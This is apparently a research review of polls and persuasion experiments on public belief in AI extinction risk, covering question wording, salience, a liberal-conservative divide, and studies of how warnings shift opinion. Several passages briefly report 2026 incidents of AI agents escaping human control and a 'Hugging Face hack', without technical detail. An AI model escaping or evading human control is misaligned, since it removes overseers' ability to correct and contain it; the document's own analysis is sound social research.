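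Wording matters more when pollsters describe AI itself. In January 2023, Monmouth asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 41 percent said more harm, 9 percent more good and 46 percent equal amounts. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and found that 48 percent expected more good and 31 percent more harm. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people picture hostile machines. Rethink Priorities had also offered more answers between the extremes. These differences make the two polls poor evidence that Americans became more positive about AI around the time the pause letter appeared.

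Comparing polls on AI regulation also gives little evidence of whether the pause letter changed public opinion. A Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE found 82 percent support for government regulation of AI in November 2022. Monmouth found 55 percent in favour of a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, and Rethink Priorities found 70 percent with nearly the same question. The last two figures could suggest that the letter raised support, but the MITRE figure was higher than both and came from before the letter.

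Polls from 2026 also gave different results depending on what they asked. In YouGov's spring poll, 31 percent of Americans expected AI to have positive effects on society and 46 percent expected negative ones. But when the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked about using AI "in science and technology", 45 percent thought it would make life better for the average person and 35 percent thought it would make life worse. People probably thought of new medicines when asked about science and technology, and of chatbots or lay-offs when asked about society.

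### Salience

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 percent of respondents thought humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, while only 6 percent listed AI among their two most important issues.

A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. Only about 2 percent thought extinction likely and did rank AI as a top issue, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen ranked it as a top issue. These fractions are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to whether a voter treats it as a priority.

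Perhaps the respondents did not believe that extinction is likely. Agreeing with a pollster is easy, and people who fully accepted the danger would presumably rank it above grocery prices. Or they may believe it but not see how voting could help. Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see an effect on their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a priority. Jain also says that anyone who claims to know the political implications yet is lying.

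Earlier polls fit this account. In British polling in 2023, about three times as many people first associated AI with everyday matters such as jobs as with human survival. Rethink Priorities found that worry about AI was more closely correlated with expecting it to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. The polls before September 2026 therefore provide little evidence that the warnings put AI on the public agenda. More Americans had heard about AI each year, and many called it a threat to humanity when asked, but very few named it unprompted as a leading issue.

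### The polls of September 2026

Polling in early 2026 showed little sign that fear of extinction was rising. In February and March, 41 percent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. Because AI is a technology, the share concerned about AI specifically could be no higher if people answered consistently. The polls of April 2023 showed that people are not perfectly consistent, but the figure makes a large rise before the spring unlikely.

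Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The next day Lost Coast Outpost, a local news site in northern California, asked its readers whether they were worried about AI killing everyone (*POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?*, 2026, which gives Coxon's first name as David). The poll sampled only the site's visitors, so it can't measure public opinion, but it does show how fast the subject reached small newsrooms. Brumfiel's *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (2026) reported on 15 September that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the previous week. In a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw such a risk.

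CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after the resignation, reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were hopeful about scientific advances but fearful for jobs, and pessimism outweighed optimism overall. They wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

Quinnipiac University in Connecticut published the most detailed of these polls, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September. It found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, a total of 73 percent. This is far above any figure in YouGov's series, but the two pollsters asked different questions, so the gap does not show that concern had nearly doubled. YouGov asks about AI actually ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about systems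 that "could potentially threaten" survival, and a person who saw only a small chance of that could reasonably say they were somewhat concerned.

When asked to choose, 52 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Although the news that month was full of stories about agents escaping human control, the result suggests that the researchers who warn of misalignment had not persuaded most of the public that it is the main danger. Still, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Forty-seven percent wanted companies to slow down, and another 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

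In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Opinion had already soured by then. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that spring that seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The escaped agents, the July letter from more than 1,100 staff, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace all came between the two polls, but they did little to change people's expectations for their own daily lives.

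YouGov's polls from the same weeks, however, suggest that concern about AI was rising. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) draws on a poll taken for The Economist from 18 to 21 September. In Britain, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed what YouGov called a series of warnings that week. These results are compatible with Quinnipiac's, because someone can become more afraid of a future catastrophe and still find a chatbot as useful or as annoying as before. If the researchers' warnings worked, they would produce this pattern, since they were about catastrophe and not daily life, but the escapes alone would produce it equally well. Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that does not clearly separate the incidents from the warnings.

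### People interviewed on either side of a warning

When important news breaks during a survey, researchers can compare people who answered in the few days before the news with those who answered in the few days after it. If the order of the interviews was close to random, the two groups should differ only in what they had heard. Political scientists have used this method to study terrorist attacks. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the pause letter, Hinton's departure or Coxon's resignation, although each was sudden enough for the method.

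The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 Americans in February and March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July. Cinemas began showing *The AI Doc* between the two rounds, and AI company staff published their letter in July. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 42 to 39 percent. Among the people interviewed twice, the average fall was 1.4 points, with a 95 percent range from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also did not change significantly.

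The Center did not ask about extinction, so its survey can't rule out an effect on fear of extinction alone. The survey closed more than seven weeks before Coxon resigned. The second round also shows how difficult the interrupted-survey method would be to use. The Center interviewed 652 people in the second half of June and 668 in July, with a margin of error of about 5 points for each group. An event between the two periods would have had to shift opinion by about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance, which is more than YouGov's extinction series moved in all of 2024.

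The survey could detect a large shift in opinion, because it found one on another subject. Over four months, opposition to building new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, and by 12.5 points among people interviewed twice. The dispute over data centres and their local effects changed more minds in that time than three years of warnings about extinction had visibly changed in most of the series above.

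## Party and ideological divides in concern

Concern about AI ending humanity has polarized by ideology in the United States, a change that national polling totals don't show. In 2023, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives told YouGov they were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, so a 3-point gap had become a 17-point gap in the other direction.

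Only liberals' level of concern changed. Conservatives did not become more concerned during more than three years of warnings. They did not become less concerned either, which is evidence against the warnings having caused a backlash on the right.

The rise among liberals and the change in the gap are unlikely to be due to chance. A YouGov sample of 1,100 would normally include about 300 liberals and 300 conservatives. If each poll did, the rise is about 3.6 standard errors and the change in the gap is about 2.7.

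### When the gap opened

The AI agents that escaped over the summer and the staff letter in July could both have contributed to the rise. Coxon's resignation on 8 September could have contributed only if YouGov interviewed people for the later figures after that date, and it is unclear whether it did.

YouGov also asked the extinction question between its June 2025 and September 2026 polls, from 31 March to 2 April 2026. Overall, 45 percent were concerned, including 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans. That 4-point gap is less than one standard error. Democrats and Republicans differed more clearly from independents, of whom only 38 percent were concerned and 22 percent were not sure.

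Some of the ideological gap may have existed by April. The spring figures are for parties and the September ones are for ideologies, so comparing them does not show that the gap opened over the summer. Many Democrats call themselves moderates. Suppose that six in ten Democrats were liberals, and that 61 percent of those liberals were already concerned in the spring. The party's average would then have been 52 percent if only 38 or 39 percent of the other Democrats were concerned, which is quite possible.

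Other polls from before the summer found small gaps or none. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 people begun in February 2026, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned about some technology ending the human race. With that many respondents, the 9-point gap is probably real. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys, the share of Democrats who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 45 to 41 percent, and the Republican share fell from 38 to 36. General pessimism about AI, as distinct from fear of extinction, had not polarized by mid-July.

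*Study Report*, by Travis M. (October 2025), found the least division. For the study, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 possible harms from AI, including job losses, deepfakes and superintelligence. None of three measures of political leaning predicted a person's average concern. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16), but political leaning had no notable link with concern about the other 14 harms. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI has not yet been politicized.

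This result is weaker than it looks. The three measures (overall, fiscal and social conservatism) overlap heavily, so a regression that includes all of them may fail to detect an effect of any one. For single harms, the study ignored correlations weaker than 0.15, but a correlation just below that could still mean a gap of more than 10 points between the most liberal and most conservative thirds of the sample. The study is good evidence against a gap as large as the one on party-political issues such as abortion, but it can't rule out one the size YouGov found the following February.

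The divide was much clearer by late September. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Together, the polls suggest that a modest gap existed by early 2026 and widened after mid-July, although no single question was asked throughout the period.

Gaps between groups can also disappear. When YouGov tested its extinction question in April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Concern then varied far more by age than by ideology. In the spring 2026 poll, the shares for those two age groups were 43 and 44 percent. One September reading is therefore a poor basis for predicting that liberals and conservatives will remain divided.

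### Why different questions give different gaps

The table shows how much the difference between Democrats and Republicans varies with the question. All the polls are from 2026.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about technology's effect on the environment | 75% | 39% | 36 | YouGov, February–March |
| Concerned about technology's effect on economic inequality | 70% | 44% | 26 | YouGov, February–March |
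| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov, September |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| AI will reduce the number of American jobs | 72% | 56% | 16 | YouGov, March–April |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| AI should be more regulated | 83% | 77% | 6 | YouGov, March–April |
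| Concerned about AI ending the human race | 52% | 48% | 4 | YouGov, March–April |
| AI will have a positive impact on medical research | 57% | 57% | 0 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March |
| Concerned about technology's effect on moral values | 63% | 75% | −12 | YouGov, February–March |

Democrats and Republicans differ most on subjects that divided them long before ChatGPT. Democrats who already worry about pollution and inequality, and Republicans who already worry about moral decline, will also worry about how a new technology affects those problems. Extinction had not divided the parties before the summer, so people had less reason to answer along party lines.

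A question about "the risks of AI" lets respondents choose which risks to think about. Democrats may have thought of jobs, energy use and discrimination as well as rogue agents, so the 24-point gap in September may partly reflect differences over those older subjects. The gap also depends on the wording of the answers, because it counts only people who chose "very serious". A Republican who thought the risks fairly serious would be left out. YouGov's extinction figures, by contrast, combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

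Comparing ideologies usually gives a larger gap than comparing parties, because each party includes moderates. In a May 2026 poll, CBS News (2026) found that 78 percent of liberals, 65 percent of moderates and 56 percent of conservatives expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The 22-point gap between liberals and conservatives is larger than the 16-point gap between the parties in YouGov's poll six weeks earlier, but both polls probably measure the same disagreement. The 17-point ideological gap on extinction would probably also be smaller if YouGov reported it by party.

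### Regulation, and splits within the parties

Regulating AI divides Americans by party less than regulating business in general does. In November 2025 the progressive campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters which of two worries about government regulation they shared. *National AI Toplines* (2025) shows that on business in general, 65 percent of Democrats chose one worry and 61 percent of Republicans chose the other. On AI, 71 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans chose the same worry. Demand Progress campaigns on the issue, but a biased sample could not easily have produced this contrast, because both questions were in the same survey and had similar wording.

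Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found similar support for more AI regulation in both parties, and that views of AI differed more by gender and age than by party (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, in *Views of AI and data centers*). Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said that demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue", since majorities across the political spectrum say the government has done too little.

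Patterson is right about the majorities, but the table shows a gap of 22 points on his centre's question and only 6 on YouGov's. The most likely reason is that YouGov asked what should happen to AI, whereas his centre asked respondents to judge what the government had done. A Republican who wants stricter rules may still hesitate to criticise President Trump's government. Even so, the share of Republicans who said "too little" rose from 53 to 58 percent between spring and summer.

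Republicans are most divided over whether the states or the federal government should make the rules for AI. In YouGov's spring poll, 43 percent of them supported letting the federal government block state AI laws, 28 percent opposed it and 28 percent were not sure. Democrats opposed it by 50 percent to 21. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 31 percent said it had done about the right amount.

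Democrats agree more about regulating AI than about whether it threatens extinction. Although 83 percent said in the spring that they wanted AI more regulated, 36 percent were not very or not at all concerned about AI ending the human race, and another 12 percent were not sure. Many people in both parties evidently want regulation for reasons other than extinction, so campaigners for regulation do not need to persuade them of that risk first.

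### Cues from Trump and other politicians

Republican leaders have sent voters conflicting cues about AI risk. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. That October David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators, and in December Trump signed an order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. Steve Bannon, however, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley wants the government to evaluate the danger of losing control of AI.

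The clearest sign that people followed a cue from their party's leader is in their answers about state laws. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 57 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI, and 15 percent of each party preferred the states. If these preferences had guided their answers, Democrats should have been at least as willing as Republicans to let the federal government block state laws. But Republicans were twice as likely to support this, which was also Trump's position. Some respondents may instead have read the question as being about reducing regulation, which Republicans often favour.

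The September poll is also consistent with Republicans taking cues from their leaders. The share of independents who called AI's risks very serious was 8 points below that of Democrats and 16 points above that of Republicans, so Republicans differed more from independents than Democrats did. Reassurance from those leaders could have kept Republicans' concern down while the summer's incidents alarmed other people. Cues on the left may have raised concern, since Senator Bernie Sanders had been warning about AI and in December 2025 called for a moratorium on new data centres.

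Party cues don't fully explain the divide in concern, because politicians from both parties responded to Coxon's warning within two days. The share of conservatives who feared extinction also held steady at about 44 percent, although a strong signal to dismiss the risk should have lowered it.

### Other explanations

Distrust of technology companies is common in both parties but more common among Democrats. In Demand Progress' poll, 78 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans distrusted AI companies to prioritize safety enough. Ten months later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 percent of all Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust can't explain the change by itself, because it already existed in November 2025, and the parties were still only 4 points apart on extinction the following spring. But it may have affected who believed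 the later warnings, since people who already distrusted the companies had less need to change their views to accept them.

The dispute over data centres is a poor explanation. Between the Center's two surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. Neither party's supporters became more pessimistic about AI in general. The gap between the parties on data centres narrowed slightly, though the dispute could have turned more partisan after July.

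Republicans may also react to the researchers themselves. They trust scientists less than Democrats do, and Coxon came from a company that a Trump adviser had publicly attacked. But a general distrust of scientists also fits the timing poorly, because academics issued their best-known warnings in 2023, when conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals. Right-leaning outlets were also covering the subject, and between 2022 and 2024 they mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones did.

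The change of president may matter more than any of this. Joe Biden was president in 2023, but by 2026 the officials who would oversee AI answered to Trump. In its February survey, YouGov found that 50 percent of Republicans but only 29 percent of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly. A liberal whose view of the technology had not changed could still think disaster more likely under a government they distrusted. This explains why the gap reversed, but not why it was still so small in the spring, more than a year into Trump's term.

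The explanation that best fits the timing is that the summer's incidents and warnings gave everyone a reason to worry, and that liberals were readier to act on it because they already distrusted the companies and the government. If so, the researchers' warnings were at most one cause of the division, and the polls can't show how much they contributed.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

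Daily interviews from early September, broken down by ideology, would show whether liberals' concern jumped after Coxon's resignation or had been climbing since the escapes. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be better, because people choose their own ideological labels. If some worried conservatives began calling themselves moderates, the gap would widen without anyone changing their mind about AI.

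Pollsters could test whether elite cues cause the partisan gap. In John Zaller's account, people who follow politics closely hear the most cues, so the gap should be largest among them. If it were just as large among people who ignore politics, cues would be a less plausible cause. Pollsters could also compare Democrats and Republicans who distrust AI companies equally. If distrust is the main cause, most of the gap should disappear.

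YouGov could test the effect of the change of president by asking again about the nine threats to humanity on its 2023 list and reporting the answers by ideology. If liberals fear extinction because Trump is in charge, they should also have become more afraid of nuclear war. If only their fear of AI rose, something specific to AI must have changed.

YouGov also found worry about AI rising in Britain in September, which allows another comparison because Trump does not lead a party there. If concern grew equally on the British left and right, American party politics would be the more likely cause of the American gap. If Britain showed a similar split, the cause would more likely be something liberals in both countries share, such as distrust of large technology companies.

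## Experiments on whether warnings change beliefs

Campaigners, bloggers and academics have tried to isolate the effect of a single warning about AI catastrophe, which polls can't do. Most found that belief in the risk rose immediately afterwards, but the size of the rise depended heavily on how they measured it. Only one of them is known to have questioned the same people again weeks later.

### Real news items

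The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risk, tested articles and videos from well-known news outlets. In April 2023 it recruited 350 American adults through Prolific, the pool of survey-takers that Rethink Priorities also used, and showed each of seven items to 50 of them. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction and rated their concern from 0 to 10, both before and after reading or watching. The rises in the table are approximate.

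| News item | Rise in average estimate (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| The Economist | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | 4 | 0.9 |
| TIME, by Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |

Yudkowsky's article raised estimates most. The article by Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was one of the two weakest items. Median estimates rose least for CNN, the two Fox items and Barten's article, so a few people whose estimates rose very sharply may account for much of the average rise for those items.

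The Observatory also asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. After the Economist item, 52 percent gave AI more prominence than before, compared with about 30 percent after the Fox items. This is the least informative of the three measures, because someone who has just read about AI causing extinction will naturally think of AI when asked what might cause it, whether or not the article was convincing.

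More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, and about 58 percent trusted Fox. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better. That may be true, but the items also differed in length, content and the people who appeared in them, and the Fox video raised estimates as much as The Economist did. To isolate the effect of trust, the Observatory would have had to show the same article under different logos.

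The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. People who answer the same question twice within minutes can usually guess what the experimenter hopes to see, and some will change their answer simply because they have thought about it longer. A group that read about something else would have shown how much of the rise of 4 to 11 points came from these effects.

An earlier round of the study, in December 2022, covered the United States and the Netherlands. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports that people in both countries generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. A CNN video featuring Hawking did much better in December than the CNN video did in April.

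The share of participants who listed AI before seeing any news item rose from 6.9 percent in December to 12.3 percent in April. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks coverage of ChatGPT may have caused the rise, and it later put the figure at 24 percent. Later experiments therefore had fewer participants who were new to the idea.

### Placebos and a follow-up

In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked about 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their date of birth. Four essays argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth was a placebo about whether the universe is a computer simulation. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that concern about AI rose by an average of 0.5 on a ten-point scale. People who read a warning were significantly more concerned afterward than the placebo group, but no warning was clearly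 more persuasive than the others.

This rise is smaller than any the Observatory found on a similar scale. The placebo could explain the difference, but 60 percent of Alexander's readers already knew the debate fairly well, so they may also have had less to learn.

Alexander worried that people would remember their first answer and deliberately give a higher one after reading, so he asked only half of them beforehand. The other half gave similar answers after reading, which makes that explanation unlikely. One of his readers pointed out that politeness could still have affected the answers. People who like a blogger may agree a little more with whatever he seems to want them to believe, and most could tell that an essay about simulations was not meant to frighten them about AI.

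A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained, or roughly 0.3 points, and all four warning groups were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. However, only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who completed the first survey completed the second, and those who had lost interest in AI risk were probably less likely to return. If the effects of warnings generally fade at a similar rate, public concern would probably have fallen gradually after the spring of 2023, unless later warnings reached enough people to make up for it.

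*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a study by AI Impacts, found a smaller effect with a different kind of message. The researchers polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

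One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. As expected, it was among the three worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from noise. At the least, a person's opinion of an argument is a poor guide to whether it changed their mind. For example, one participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

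The answer format also affected the results. People's estimates shifted more in both directions when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice, and were lower when they chose from ranges on buttons. Such details could easily produce a rise of 1.3 points in a poll that AI Impacts calls "small and scrappy".

Researchers find that many more people are persuaded if they ask them whether they have changed their minds. In the pilot study behind *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about AI's catastrophic risks, and 79 percent then said they were more concerned. That is almost four times the share who raised their estimates in the main AI Impacts poll. The material may have been better, but people also find it easy to say that a warning they have just received affected them.

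In experiments at the University of Zurich, the largest randomized test, headlines about existential risk increased concern about catastrophic risks, Neuroscience News reports. It therefore seems clear that a warning can raise concern, at least briefly.

### Fear and hope

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles, to test whether the tone of a warning matters. All three said that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful version covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

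Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fearful article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the fearful article, 9 percent gave existential risk the top rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who gave the bottom rating was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which may have reduced its effect.

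The frightening article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Readers who expected regulation to work were more likely to support it, and the hopeful article made it sound more likely to work. Researchers who want new laws may therefore gain little by frightening people without describing a remedy. Hawking gave that kind of warning on the BBC in 2014, while Russell's Reith Lectures ended with a remedy and were closer to the mixed article.

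Random assignment makes this study much better than the Observatory's at showing that the articles caused the change. The evidence that fear caused it is weaker, because the student wrote one article for each tone and any other difference between the three could have affected the answers. The student tried to address this by asking readers which emotions they had felt, but people who already thought AI dangerous would probably also have felt more fear. The student also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Participants answered straight after reading, so the study can't show whether fear lasts longer than hope.

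### A book talk at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

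Kestin and Soares also ran the survey reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

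That 20-point jump overstates the talk's effect. Because the ranges are 20 points wide, the median can jump 20 points when only a few people move up a range. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. Average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement with the extinction statement, already at 93 percent, rose to 96 percent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent.

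People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All the groups started with similar estimates, so a starting point near 100 percent does not explain why most experts kept their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments. The experts may also have already heard everything in the talk. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, which is far too few to show that the talk made experts less worried.

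The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so people whom Soares had just shaken might have decided that they had known only a little beforehand. This could explain part of the pattern in the table. Alexander's experiment gives the pattern only weak support. His less familiar readers became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 overall, a difference he did not consider meaningful.

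Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the other weaknesses. The audience was self-selected, and even before the talk its median estimate was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in 2023. Anonymity may have reduced the pressure to agree with the speaker but could not remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and people annoyed by the talk would have had less reason to complete the second. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to test whether the change lasted.

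### The Munk Debate

Soares had faced objections from a moderator, but Bengio and Tegmark debated two researchers who believed the objections they raised. At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Against it, LeCun repeated his argument that people would not build unsafe AI. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that AI would remain below human level for a long time and that talk of extinction distracted from real problems. Bengio said that he too had thought superhuman AI was far off, until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind.

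Before the 2023 Munk Debate on AI, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing towards the sceptics, who therefore won under the rules. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives the swing as 4 points, and another account gives it as 6, with agreement falling to 61 percent. The voting system apparently failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. An unknown number of people replied, and the swing could easily reflect who replied rather than any change in opinion.

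An article that Munk Debates (2023) promoted the following week said instead that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. But 3 percent was the net swing, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. It would have been the same if 20 percent of the audience had moved to the sceptics and 17 percent had moved the other way.

The vote is weak evidence that the sceptics persuaded anyone, and most of the audience still agreed with the motion afterwards. But it also provides no evidence that two of the best-known people warning about AI could win over an open-minded audience when equally qualified researchers were there to respond. AI Impacts found something similar by accident. In its first round, it printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

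Experiments that show people a warning by itself may therefore exaggerate its effect in public, where a sceptic often appears in the same article. But rebuttals don't always matter so much. When YouGov tested its question about a pause in April 2023, adding the critics' case lowered support by one point. A person can want companies to be more careful while remaining unsure whether those companies might kill everyone.

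### Who gives the warning

Researchers who compare messengers have usually changed the message too. In his survey of experts, Field randomly assigned each person one of four texts. Russell's text summarised the worry about alignment. One by Bill Joy, a computer scientist, dealt mostly with the dangers of other technologies, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, a WIRED news story included for comparison, mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk.

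The experts liked Russell's text best, but none of the four texts clearly changed their beliefs. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could have missed a modest effect. Russell's text may have done well because of his reputation or because he argued better. Some readers objected to extrapolation from past trends, an objection that would apply whoever made the argument.

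No published experiment seems to have attributed the same extinction warning to an academic, a laboratory employee and a chief executive. The closest experiment concerned AI's environmental impact, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. The source might matter more for warnings about extinction, because few people can check the claim themselves and so have more reason to consider who is making it. Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, but *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that their views of AI scientists are less politicized. Warnings from AI scientists may therefore be less persuasive than those from climate scientists, but also less divisive.

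AI Impacts tested an argument that cited experts as a group, saying that they give extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 percent. Of all the arguments, including the one about music, this did worst at raising estimates. Before reading anything, participants had given an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent, so a reader of the results suggested that many of them had just learned that experts were less worried than they were. If that is right, the 5 percent figure, which campaigners often quote to alarm people, could reassure much of the public. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent would be less likely to do so. AI Impacts did not test a message about how many experts agree, which might work differently from a message about probability.

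In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. The July script said that people should worry about catastrophe because the executives Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

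For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with an account of that summer's Hugging Face hack. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants no longer saw future dangers as implausible scaremongering. Engagious gives no scores, and it also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are also too small to represent liberals or conservatives nationally. Still, an incident has an advantage over a warning, because listeners don't have to trust anyone's prediction.

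The July groups match the national polls, in which liberals became more afraid of extinction and conservatives did not. The August groups are harder to reconcile with the polls, because a story that worked on both liberals and conservatives should have raised concern among conservatives nationally too. Perhaps most conservatives never heard it, since most participants, liberal or conservative, had not known about the Hugging Face incident until Engagious told them.

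## Experiments on distraction from present harms and on willingness to act

Critics say that warnings about extinction from AI draw attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms, misinformation and job losses. Some campaigners who fear extinction worry instead that the people they frighten won't do anything about it. Researchers have tested both ideas on the public, but much less on journalists, funders and legislators.

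### The distraction objection

The objection that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who thought misguided fears about AI might divert resources in unproductive directions. In a 2022 interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because the stories are vivid, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

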